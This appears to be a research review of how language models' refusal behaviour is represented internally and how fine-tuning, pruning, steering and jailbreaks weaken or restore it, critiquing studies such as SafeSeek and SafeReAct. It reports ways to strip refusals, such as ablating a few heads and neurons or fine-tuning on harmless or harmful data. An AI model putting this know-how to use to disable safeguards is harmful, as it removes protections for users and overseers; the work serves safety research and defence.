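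A small change in weights can still have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose $u$ is a direction of length 1 that marks unsafe requests. The update

$$\Delta W = -W u u^\top$$

removes a weight matrix's response to $u$ and leaves its response to every perpendicular direction unchanged. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the size of this change for a typical direction is $1/\sqrt{4096}$ of the size of $W$, or about 1.6 per cent. The total change in the weights therefore says little about how completely training has altered one behaviour. What it does suggest is that most other abilities, and perhaps most of the old unsafe behaviour, could remain in the network.

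In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, also from 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about toxic language. They identified MLP components in GPT-2 Medium that promote toxic words, then trained the model with DPO to avoid such text. The training hardly changed these components. Instead, the model learned to bypass them by shifting the activations that reach them, so that they became active less often.

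*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang et al., 2025) argued that this explanation is incomplete. In four models, the reduced activity of toxic neurons accounted for only a minority of DPO's effect. Most of it came from small changes spread over many other neurons, some of which actively counteracted toxicity. This challenges Lee and colleagues' account of how training lowered toxicity, but not their finding that DPO left the toxic components in place. Avoiding toxic words is also a different task from refusing a request, so the result may not apply to refusal.

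### Three ways of teaching refusal

Developers can teach the same behaviour in different ways, and Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this produces different mechanisms. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each by three methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** imitates example replies, including refusals.
- **Reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT)** adds written reasoning, generated by GPT-4o, about whether the request is safe.
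- **Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)** learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, as DPO does, but needs no frozen copy of the model.

The SFT and Ra-SFT models learned from the same 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so the researchers built its set of 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset instead. Differences between ORPO and the other methods may therefore come from the examples as well as the method.

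| Model | Method | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused | Most influential component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 47.8% | 59.6% | Attention head |
| | Ra-SFT | 45.3% | 42.8% | MLP block |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | MLP block |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 44.2% | 36.0% | MLP block |
| | Ra-SFT | 38.6% | 0.8% | MLP block |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% | MLP block |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 35.3% | 62.4% | MLP block |
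| | Ra-SFT | 36.6% | 24.0% | MLP block |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 32.0% | MLP block |

Of the three methods, ORPO gave the best resistance to jailbreaks in every model. Ra-SFT led to the fewest refusals of harmless requests in Gemma and Qwen, and ORPO led to the fewest in Llama. The harmless requests were chosen to look dangerous, so these refusal rates would be lower in ordinary use.

Qwen's refusals depend mainly on MLP blocks under all three training methods. Its most influential attention head, which appeared after ORPO training, had an effect of 0.19, compared with 0.48 for the leading MLP block. The ranking was stable when the researchers resampled their prompts. Llama changed more across the methods. After SFT, its most influential component was an attention head that suppresses refusal, with an effect of −0.33. That effect weakened to −0.20 with Ra-SFT and −0.15 with ORPO, while MLP blocks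 became more important.

Two features of the analysis favour MLP blocks. An MLP block is much larger than an attention head, so replacing its output tends to have a greater effect. The researchers also examined individual components only in the five layers with the strongest effect on refusal, all late in the network, so their search excluded heads that recognise harm in the early layers. The finding that Qwen relies on MLP blocks is compatible with the detection heads that Chu and colleagues found in other Qwen models, because the two studies looked at different steps in refusal.

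The training method also affected the refusal direction. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions resembled each other more than either resembled the Ra-SFT direction. Nguyen and colleagues infer that training on reasoning installs a different kind of mechanism. The timing of the decision to refuse may explain part of the difference. Their Ra-SFT versions of Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before they answer, and Weng and colleagues found that strong refusal writing begins only when the answer does. An SFT model is already preparing its refusal at the end of the prompt, when these models are only about to start reasoning.

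Steering gave some further evidence that recognition and execution are separate. In Gemma after Ra-SFT, adding the refusal direction lowered the jailbreak success rate by 18.8 percentage points at the layers where the direction was most pronounced, and by about 5 points at the layers with the largest causal effect. But the first group of layers was mostly earlier in the network, so the added signal had more layers in which to take effect. In Qwen after Ra-SFT, the two groups of layers coincided.

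Nguyen and colleagues trained only one model for each combination, so they can't separate the effect of the method from chance variation between training runs. Even two runs of the same Gemma model differed on whether to refuse 18 of 256 harmless prompts. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that two models with similar refusal rates refuse in the same way. Llama gave in to 47.8 per cent of the main jailbreak prompts after SFT and 45.3 per cent after Ra-SFT, although different kinds of component had the most influence in each case. On a second set of attacks, the rates were much further apart, at 34.3 and 6.7 per cent.

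## Whether refusal survives later training

Fine-tuning an assistant on harmless data can lead it to answer harmful requests it used to refuse. Qi and colleagues reported this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), and newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues tested two assistants before and after training them on examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

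| Model | Further training | Harmful answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| | 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| | 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| | 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| | 100 examples, all weights | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| | 100 examples, LoRA | 4.5% | 74.2% |
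| | 5,000 examples, all weights | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that refusals collapse while general abilities suffer much less. This fits Qwen after 100 examples, but it is less clear for Llama, which lost 14 points on MMLU after the same training and scored close to chance after 5,000 examples. Some of Llama's lost refusals may therefore reflect general damage. The LoRA runs are better evidence that refusal is especially fragile. After 5,000 examples, Llama had lost only 3 points on MMLU but answered 45 per cent of harmful requests, up from 6 per cent. Qwen hardly changed with the same training, so the loss also depends on the model.

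Specialising a model can have a similar effect. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by training Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. Its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent, while its score on medical exam questions fell by only 2 points. But medical training doesn't always reduce safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that, in tests of robot control, it made Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe but UltraMedical safer.

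Refusal rates can also understate the harm fine-tuning does. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini seldom answered harmful requests, but when they did, their answers could be more toxic than the original model's.

### Masked, disconnected or erased

A fall in the refusal rate doesn't show what has happened to the safety mechanism inside the model. The mechanism may be masked, meaning it is intact but something outweighs it or harmful requests no longer trigger it. It may be disconnected, meaning its parts remain but no longer drive the output. Or training may have erased its parts.

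A toy model shows why these are hard to tell apart. Suppose that a model refuses when

$$w\,r > c,$$

where $r$ is the strength of the internal signal for refusing, $w$ is how strongly later layers act on that signal, and $c$ is everything that favours answering. An assistant with $r = 4$, $w = 1$ and $c = 2$ refuses. Raising $c$ to 6 masks the refusal, cutting $w$ to 0.3 largely disconnects it, and reducing $r$ to zero erases it. A user would see a harmful answer each time.

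Suppose a reminder in the prompt doubles $r$. Both the masked model and the disconnected one then refuse again, because 8 is more than 6 and 2.4 is more than 2. Suppressing a new ability that competes with refusal, so that $c$ falls to 1, also restores refusals in both. In the toy model, such recovery therefore rules out complete erasure, but it doesn't distinguish masking from a weakened connection. To do that, researchers need to estimate $w$. They can add the same amount of the refusal signal to the models from before and after training, and compare how much more each one then favours refusing.

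| Observation | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder in the prompt restores refusals | Masked | A weakened connection, or the model following the prompt without any earlier mechanism |
| Suppressing the new ability restores refusals | Masked | A weakened connection, or damage that stops the model giving usable answers |
| The model recognises harm internally but answers anyway | Masked or disconnected | Recognition left over from pretraining, with everything that safety training added gone |
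| Refusals return only after as much training as a model new to refusal would need | Erased | An inefficient method of retraining |

The third observation is the easiest to overinterpret. Weng and colleagues found that probes can detect harmfulness even in base models, so a probe that still works after fine-tuning may show only that something from pretraining has survived. For the last observation, researchers need a comparison model that was never trained to refuse, like the controls in Jain and colleagues' retraining experiments.

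### The case for masking

Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that later training masks safety mechanisms without removing them. They mainly studied reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training existing Llama and Qwen models on worked solutions from its much larger model R1. The two smallest are R1-distilled Llama 8B (R1-8B) and R1-distilled Qwen 7B (R1-7B).

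They first added text to the prompt using three existing methods. One includes examples of the model declining harmful requests, another adds wording found by an optimisation procedure, and the third reminds the model to behave responsibly. JailbreakBench and AdvBench are sets of harmful requests, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

| Model | Added to the prompt | Harmful, JailbreakBench | Harmful, AdvBench | Correct, GSM8K |
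|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | Nothing | 33% | 29% | 88% |
| | Demonstrations | 17% | 1% | 77% |
| | Optimised wording | 19% | 21% | 81% |
| | Reminder | 27% | 13% | 75% |
| R1-7B | Nothing | 45% | 29% | 92% |
| | Demonstrations | 23% | 1% | 81% |
| | Optimised wording | 29% | 11% | 87% |
| | Reminder | 34% | 17% | 83% |

Every addition made both models safer and worse at maths. Li and colleagues take the gain in safety to mean that the safety mechanism is still there, and the loss in maths to mean that it competes with reasoning. The prompts show that these models can refuse more often, but a model can copy a refusal from a demonstration without having a safety mechanism of its own. Copying might also explain why demonstrations nearly eliminated harmful answers on one set of requests but only halved them on the other. The fall in maths accuracy is weak evidence of competition, because any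 extra text might distract a model from a maths problem. Adding an irrelevant passage of the same length would show how much of the fall has to do with safety.

### Removing weights used for reasoning

Li and colleagues then tested the competition directly. If reasoning masks refusal, removing the weights that matter most for reasoning should bring refusals back. They scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the input it receives,

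$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

where $X_j$ collects the values of input $j$ over a set of texts. They computed the scores once on reasoning problems and once on safety data built from AdvBench. From the top 40 per cent of weights for reasoning, they took out any that were also in the top 30 per cent for safety, and set the remainder to zero. Both models then gave far fewer harmful answers. Setting a random 20 per cent to zero had no such effect.

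The random control differs from the main test in more than its connection with reasoning. It removes about a fifth of the weights that matter most for safety, while the main test removes none of them. It may also remove a different share of the weights overall. If the two rankings were unrelated, the main test would remove $0.4 \times 0.7 = 28$ per cent of the weights, but the share could be anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent, depending on how much the rankings overlap.

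A fairer control would spare the same safety weights and remove an equal number that matter for some other ability, such as translation. If refusals still returned, the cause would be the sparing of safety weights rather than the loss of reasoning. Another useful test would remove the top weights for reasoning without sparing any safety weights. If refusals returned in that case, the masking account would be much stronger, because the procedure would no longer use safety data to decide which weights to keep.

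Choosing which weights to keep can itself train a network, as Yu and colleagues' mask did. This method keeps all the weights most active on safety data and removes others, which could make the model more likely to refuse even if reasoning played no part.

The tests are also partly circular. Li and colleagues chose the pruning percentages by how safe the pruned model was on JailbreakBench, and chose which weights to spare using data built from AdvBench. They then measured success on the same two benchmarks, without error bars. A low rate of harmful answers also doesn't guarantee refusal, since a model too damaged to give usable instructions would score well. Counting clear refusals, and checking that the pruned models still answer harmless questions, would show whether the models are refusing or just damaged.

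### Whose safety mechanism came back?

Li and colleagues say they recovered the models' original safety mechanism. But they also say that repair methods requiring an aligned parent don't suit the R1-distilled models, because DeepSeek did not start from aligned models. Ward and colleagues likewise say that R1-8B was trained from the Llama-3.1-8B base model. If so, R1-8B never had the refusal training that Meta gave its own Llama assistant. It would have had no assistant's safety mechanism to keep or lose, so the difference in safety between R1-8B and Meta's assistant would not measure how much safety was lost in later training.

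It is less clear which model R1-7B was trained from. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states that it was an instruction-tuned version of Qwen specialised in maths. If so, R1-7B started from an assistant, though not necessarily one with much safety training.

R1-8B may have inherited its ability to refuse from pretraining, as it did the backtracking direction. Yang and colleagues found some evidence for this when they derived refusal vectors from the ordinary Llama and Qwen assistants and added them to the reasoning models' activations. Harmful answers fell from 45 to 21 per cent in R1-8B and from 59 to 27 per cent in R1-7B. R1-8B and the Llama assistant have only the base model in common, so a vector that works in both probably relies on something already present in that base model.

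The ability to refuse could also have come from R1's worked solutions. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that small differences in the opening sentence of a distilled model's reasoning can fully determine whether the model refuses. The same openings had similar effects in other models distilled from the same teacher. This suggests that the models learned at least some of their refusal habits from R1. If so, the reasoning training that supposedly masked refusal also taught some of it.

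OpenThinker-7B is a better test of whether refusal survives later training, because its developers built it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant that already had safety training. OpenThinker-7B gives harmful answers to 43 per cent of JailbreakBench requests. But Li and colleagues report the prompt and pruning experiments only for R1-7B and R1-8B, so testing the claim this way would require repeating both experiments on OpenThinker-7B and its parent.

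### Did the repair restore refusal or teach it?

Li and colleagues also built a repair, SafeReAct, which trains a reasoning model to process harmful requests in the way its pruned version does. For each harmful request $x$, the training reduces

$$\sum_{i} \left\lVert M^{(i)}(x) - M^{(i)}_{\text{pruned}}(x + s) \right\rVert,$$

where $M^{(i)}$ is the activation of the model under repair at layer $i$, and $s$ is an added instruction not to produce harmful or misleading content. The sum covers every fifth layer. A second term keeps the activations on reasoning problems close to the original ones. Only low-rank corrections to the weights change, over 300 training steps.

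| Model | Harmful, JailbreakBench | Harmful, AdvBench | Correct, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 33% → 0% | 29% → 1% | 88% → 87% |
| R1-7B | 45% → 1% | 29% → 0% | 92% → 91% |
| R1-14B | 23% → 0% | 21% → 1% | 94% → 94% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43% → 0% | 28% → 0% | 93% → 91% |

The repair also worked on two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and on a finance model. On Llama-3-8B-UltraMedical, it reduced harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 66 to 6 per cent and lowered the score on medical questions by 3 points. UltraMedical had done badly on JailbreakBench before the repair even though it was the only model that medical training had made safer in the robot-control tests, so a good result on one safety test evidently doesn't carry over to another. The repaired models still refused only 3 or 4 per cent of a set of harmless prompts.

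The repair is impressive engineering, because training on SafeChain, a set of more than 50,000 harmful requests with safe reasoning and replies, reduced harmful answers less and lowered GSM8K accuracy by 13 to 25 points. But it is ambiguous evidence that the old mechanism survived. The repair adds new weights and trains them on harmful requests, so it could build a new link between recognising harm and refusing. Part of the target also comes from the added instruction, which the model may follow without using a hidden mechanism. Running the repair with the instruction but without pruning would show how much pruning contributes.

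The training includes no example refusals, so the model must already have been able to word one, which supports Li and colleagues' reading. But this ability is a modest requirement, since some base models refuse up to half of harmful requests. The most useful comparison would apply the same repair to a base model with no assistant training. If that model learned to refuse just as quickly, the repair's speed would not be evidence of what had survived in the others.

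### A signal that drops before the answer

A reasoning model has to keep track of the fact that a request is harmful while it writes hundreds of words, then act on it when the answer begins. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, traced where this fails. They trained a probe on final activations from refusals of harmful requests and from ordinary helpful conversations. For an activation $h$, it computes a refusal score between 0 and 1,

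$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \sigma(W^\top h + b).$$

They then applied the probe at every position from the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, including R1-distilled ones, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in better-aligned models from the same family. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, a nearly fixed sequence that closes the reasoning. Models that refused reliably, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop there.

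The pattern looks like disconnection, because the model has the relevant information but doesn't use it to refuse. The drop also comes at the point where Weng and colleagues saw Qwen reasoning models begin to favour refusing. The poorly aligned models therefore seem to fail at the step where a well-aligned model turns recognition into refusal.

The score may measure harmful subject matter rather than the intention to refuse that Yin and colleagues describe. In the probe's training data, all the refusals followed harmful requests and all the helpful replies came from ordinary conversations, so the probe could succeed by detecting harmful content alone. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reported that a model can represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A better probe would be trained on harmful requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. If that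 probe's score stayed high until the last tokens, it would be much stronger evidence of a refusal that fails late.

To find the cause, Yin and colleagues applied the probe separately to each attention head's output at the drop. A small number of heads, mostly in later layers, strongly lowered the score. When the researchers set the outputs of the 3 per cent of heads that lowered it most to zero, harmful answers fell below 10 per cent. This change in behaviour is more important than any rise in the probe's score, because removing heads chosen for lowering the score will tend to raise it whatever the probe measures, but won't necessarily change what the model writes.

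If these heads push against refusal, the late drop is due to masking. In the toy model, the heads raise $c$, and removing them lets a surviving signal through. With disconnection, the heads that used to carry the signal to the answer would no longer do so. Either masking or disconnection could lower the probe's score.

Yin and colleagues' results partly support Li and colleagues' view that reasoning interferes with refusal. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop in the score smaller and refusals more frequent. But the score stayed high through most of the reasoning, so the interference must act on the transition to the answer rather than come from a constant excess of reasoning activity that suppresses refusal from the start.

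Training on 700 examples, chosen because the score fell furthest on them, reduced R1-8B's harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 32 to 5 per cent. Training on all 40,000 examples reduced them to 2.5 per cent. 700 examples would probably not have been enough if the model had to learn everything about refusal again, though here too nobody knows how many a model new to refusal would need.

### Is the first token the weak point?

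Yang and colleagues place the failure at the other end of the reasoning. They measured how far activations in R1-distilled models point along the refusal vectors from the ordinary assistants. The values were partly similar in the two kinds of model while they processed a harmful request. At the first token of the reply, the values fell sharply in the reasoning models but stayed high in the assistants.

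The vectors may partly measure how an assistant words its opening, which would explain this drop more simply than a failure of safety. Yang and colleagues found the vectors by looking for attention heads that make an assistant begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry", instead of "Sure". The reasoning models nearly always begin with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse. R1-8B also showed a noticeable drop on harmless requests, where there was nothing to refuse.

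The size of the drop doesn't match how unsafe the models are, either. Yang and colleagues measured how much the gap between each reasoning model and its matching assistant widened at the first token, relative to the average size of the readings. The gap widened by 189 per cent for R1-8B and by only 20 per cent for R1-7B, yet R1-7B gave more harmful answers on the same test (49 per cent against 37 per cent).

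The start of the reasoning clearly affects what follows. Beginning it with the word "Safety" lowered harmful answers from 37 to 4 per cent in R1-8B and from 49 to 20 per cent in R1-7B. Adding the refusal vectors only at the first token lowered them to 7 and 15 per cent. But an opening about safety gives the model a topic to reason about, and Yamaguchi and colleagues had already found that the opening sentence can determine the outcome. The intervention shows that a small change at the start can produce a refusal, but not that refusal had been lost there. Similarly, successfully patching a component doesn't show that the component was the original cause.

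### Refusal outweighed at the output

It is hard to know how readily the R1-distilled models refused harmful requests before distillation. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by testing one assistant immediately before and after harmless training. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training, after which it answered none of the harmful requests in their test. After further training on 100 Alpaca examples, it answered 59.6 per cent of those requests.

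At each layer, they computed the best score for a word that opens a refusal minus the best score for one that opens a helpful answer. This margin is much like Weng and colleagues' refusal score.

Before the harmless training, the scores for refusal words overtook those for helpful openings in the late layers. Afterwards, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those for helpful openings rose earlier and further. This is consistent with masking, in which the old signal is still present but outweighed. However, the scores for words such as "I" or "Sorry" might also rise before many other kinds of reply. Running the same comparison on harmless requests would show how much of the remaining score is related to refusal.

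Guo and colleagues also copied the residual stream from the safe version into the altered one, one layer at a time, at the position where the reply begins. Copying at the last layer restored 96.9 per cent of the difference in the margin, and they conclude that computation in the final layer is the main cause of the change. This result doesn't support that conclusion, because little except a rescaling and the conversion into word scores follows the last layer, so copying the state there would restore nearly the whole difference wherever in the network training had caused the change. Copying from earlier layers restored much less, which does suggest that the later layers of the altered model push even a state copied from the safe version towards answering.

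A further measurement concerned how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each weight matrix, Guo and colleagues took the gradient $g_n$ of the log-probability of a refusal to each harmful request $n$ and computed the largest eigenvalue of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n g_n^\top.$$

The measure is large when small changes in some direction strongly affect the refusals. After harmless training, it rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix, compared with 1.2-fold in a matching experiment with science questions. Guo and colleagues infer that fine-tuning disturbs a narrow pathway from recognition to refusal near the output.

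Part of this increase could be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. The gradient of a refusal's log-probability is close to zero when the model is nearly certain to refuse, and it grows as the refusal becomes less likely. A model that has stopped refusing will therefore tend to have larger gradients, whatever made it stop. This doesn't explain why the value rose only in the last layers and fell in the middle ones, so the last layers may still have a distinct role. But the measurement can't establish that the change in those layers came before the loss of refusals.

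Refusals were easy to bring back. Ten safety examples were enough to reduce harmful answers to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Starting the reply with a phrase like "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, reduced harmful answers from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in one version of the model, and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in a version with much less extra safety training. Any fluent model can continue an apology with a refusal, so either drop alone is weak evidence that safety training survived. But the difference between the two suggests that more of it survived in the version that had received more, even though neither version refused reliably without the apology.

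These results make complete erasure unlikely for this kind of short, harmless training. They don't distinguish masking from a weakened connection, because Guo and colleagues did not add the same refusal signal to both versions and compare the responses. Longer training may work differently. After training on 5,000 examples with all weights updated, Llama had also lost much of its general knowledge, so some of the refusal mechanism was probably damaged too.

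### When the geometry of refusal changes

Masking and disconnection both assume that the old signal is still recognisable. Training can also distort it, so that the refusal directions end up pointing elsewhere. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They started from the view of refusal as a cone of several directions, and compared the $k$ directions that span it before training, $B_0$, with those they found by the same procedure at a later checkpoint, $B_t$. Their measure of drift is

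$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^\top B_t \rVert_*,$$

where the norm adds up the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. It gives 0 if the subspaces coincide. If every direction has turned by 30 degrees away from the old subspace, it gives 0.13, and at 60 degrees it gives 0.5.

Drift increased steadily during training, and activations on harmful requests aligned less and less with the original cone. Harmful answers also became more frequent. Asif and Amiri conclude that fine-tuning displaces and destabilises the structures behind refusal. If so, fine-tuning does more than mask refusal.

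Their main measurements, however, come from training on ten harmful examples. This training rewards the model for not refusing, so it should change the refusal directions. Harmless training has no such reward and could leave the directions much closer to where they were. The same objection applies to their measure of interference, which is the share of each training update that falls inside the refusal subspace. With four directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random update would have a share of $\sqrt{4/4096} \approx 0.03$, and training against refusal will exceed that.

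*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also examined harmful training. In five models, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07, and directions for harmfulness turned by 54.4 degrees on average. A later component that still read along the old direction would receive a substantially weaker signal, at $\cos 54.4^\circ \approx 58$ per cent of its original strength.

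When later training rotates a direction involved in refusal, the effect depends on the components that read that direction. If they change to match, the model can still refuse using the new direction. If they don't, they receive a weaker signal, and the refusal mechanism is partly disconnected even though the model still represents harm clearly. To distinguish these cases, researchers could add the old and new directions separately to the fine-tuned model's activations and compare how often each produces refusals. They should also estimate the direction twice in an unchanged model, using different prompts, to see how much sampling alone makes the estimates differ.

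Distortion also makes it harder to tell whether the original representation of refusal survived. A probe or steering vector from the earlier model may fail in the later one because the representation has moved, which would look like erasure. A vector computed afresh in the later model may work well because the new training built a replacement, so its success doesn't show that the original is still there.

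### Is there a separate safety subspace?

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a region specific to refusal in the weights or activations of five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters, and did not find one. With such a region, researchers could check whether later training had affected it.

Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the main directions of the difference. They then trained the aligned models on maths problems or on harmful replies, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along those directions. Both kinds of training were more effective with these directions than with random ones, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered more for the harmful training. In another experiment, they trained on a mixture of maths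 and harmful examples and removed the part of the weight change that lay along these directions. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced what the models had learned about maths.

They also compared the main directions of different training changes with each other. For two subspaces with bases $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ and dimensions $k_V$ and $k_W$, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)},$$

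which runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 when one contains the other. Maths training and harmful training overlapped more with each other than harmful training did with alignment. This might reflect the fact that both started from the same aligned model. But a shared starting point doesn't explain the result for models that the team had safety-trained itself, where maths training overlapped most with the safety training.

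These results are good evidence that the weights that matter for refusal also matter for learning other things. They help explain how a hundred harmless examples can disturb refusals, since any effective training is likely to use the same directions. They also count against a simple masking account, in which training leaves the safety mechanism untouched and an overactive new ability masks it.

The results for activations are less conclusive. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded activations on maths problems and on two sets of harmful prompts, and found that the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with maths. They infer that models have no distinct linear region for harmful prompts. But the overlap measure depends only on which directions the activations use, not on where along those directions they lie. If harmful prompts always gave $+3u$ along some direction $u$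 and harmless ones always gave $-3u$, with everything else the same, both sets would use the same directions and the overlap would be 1, yet a probe along $u$ would separate them perfectly.

A high overlap can also hide a small difference. If each set uses 50 directions and 49 are common to both, the overlap is at least 0.98, even if the remaining direction determines whether the model refuses. Researchers may therefore be able to detect and steer a refusal direction even when there is no separate subspace. Such a direction can exist in the activations without any weights dedicated to it, so its presence after training doesn't mean that the computations that produce it or respond to it have stayed the same.

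## Protecting and restoring safety behaviour

If a few identifiable parts of a model produce its refusals, developers should be able to preserve refusals by protecting those parts during later training, or restore lost refusals by repairing those parts. Trying either also tests whether those parts produce the refusals. But success is weak evidence unless protecting or repairing other parts of the same size works less well, because a method can also succeed without finding the right parts, by limiting how much the whole model changes or by teaching it to refuse again.

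### Leaving a safety circuit out of training

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Much as in the SafeEvo experiments, they trained masks to divide each model into a small set of attention heads and neurons that produces refusals and a large remainder that doesn't. The search used 100 examples from a set of harmful requests.

Removing 3.03 per cent of Llama's heads and 0.79 per cent of its neurons raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.8 to 96.9 per cent. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents that was not used to find these heads and neurons, the share rose from 7.9 to 81.5 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell by 5.5 points, so the removed parts also support other abilities.

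Removing a different set of parts, 0.32 per cent of neurons and no heads, ended refusals almost as well, and the model answered 96.1 per cent of requests. A third set, with 0.32 per cent of heads and 1.38 per cent of neurons, could refuse on its own. It gave no harmful answers, but a network with so little left may be unable to write usable instructions of any kind. Elsewhere in the paper, the team dismisses a low attack rate because the model had collapsed.

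They then trained both models to be more helpful, using the HelpSteer2 dataset, and compared their method with ordinary LoRA training. The table shows the share of harmful AdvBench requests that each model handled safely and its accuracy on school maths problems (GSM8K).

| Model | Safe, before | Safe, LoRA | Safe, SafeSeek | Maths, before | Maths, LoRA | Maths, SafeSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
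| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.5% | 89.8% | 93.8% | 72.5% | 71.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.2% | 90.0% | 82.6% | 83.8% |

The paper reports a headline figure of 96.5 per cent "safety retention". It doesn't define the term, but 96.5 is the average of 93.8 and 99.2. The same average for ordinary LoRA is 93.7, so the method's advantage is about 3 points.

The paper also contradicts itself about what the team froze. According to the abstract, they excluded the safety circuit from helpfulness training, but according to the method section, they trained only the circuit and froze everything else. If they left the circuit alone, the result mildly supports the idea that it produces refusals. If they trained only the circuit, refusals survived changes to the parts that supposedly produce them, perhaps because training so few parameters can't change a model much. Either version needs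 a comparison with randomly chosen heads and neurons. In the SafeEvo experiments, that control showed that training fewer parameters accounted for most of the reduction in needless refusals.

### Why freezing the right parts can fail

In 2024, Wei and colleagues reported that freezing the weights they had identified as critical to safety did not stop fine-tuning from removing refusals. SafeSeek doesn't overturn this result, even if the team did freeze the circuit. Its search selected whole heads and neurons instead of individual weights, which may have captured more of the mechanism. Its helpfulness training was also a mild test, since Llama lost only about 5 points of safety without any protection.

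Training can also bypass frozen components. Freezing a component fixes only its own operation, $c_\theta$. Training can still change its input, $h$, by changing earlier layers, and can change how the later computation, $D_\theta$, uses its output. A frozen head may therefore still be able to pass on a harm signal but no longer receive one. This is the kind of failure described in the fragility argument, and freezing components does not prevent it.

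A stronger experiment would freeze the circuit during training known to sharply reduce refusals, such as the full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples that Guo and colleagues used. A control model would get the same training with random components from the same layers frozen instead. If refusals survived only in the model with the frozen circuit, changes to the circuit's own weights would be the likely cause of the loss. If refusals disappeared in both models, researchers could patch the circuit's old inputs back in and see whether refusals returned.

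### Constraining what the model says

Developers can avoid choosing parts altogether and penalise changes in the model's output. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the strength of this penalty with the apparent danger of each batch of training data:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s.$$

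The first term rewards the model for imitating the training examples. The second measures how far its word predictions have moved from those of a frozen reference copy. The risk score $s$ runs from 0 to 1 and comes either from a probe on the activations just before the reply or from a second language model that judges replies. If $\beta$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, a batch with a risk score of 0.95 gets a $\beta$ of 0.86, so the training examples have a weight of only 0.14.

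Goel and colleagues trained five models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered about 97 per cent of harmful requests. With the adaptive penalty, they answered 2 to 9 per cent, close to the 0.3 to 9 per cent from before training. With constrained fine-tuning, an existing method whose constraint doesn't adapt to risk, they answered 4 to 14 per cent, so most of the protection doesn't depend on adapting to risk. The adaptive version also had the lower harm score in 23 of 25 comparisons across five sets of harmful requests, which suggests the protection isn't tied to the training examples. The team reports competitive performance on general instructions and school maths.

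When all the data are harmful, this method mostly stops the model from learning from them. This would preserve refusals no matter which parts of the network produced them, so the method's success is little evidence of which parts matter.

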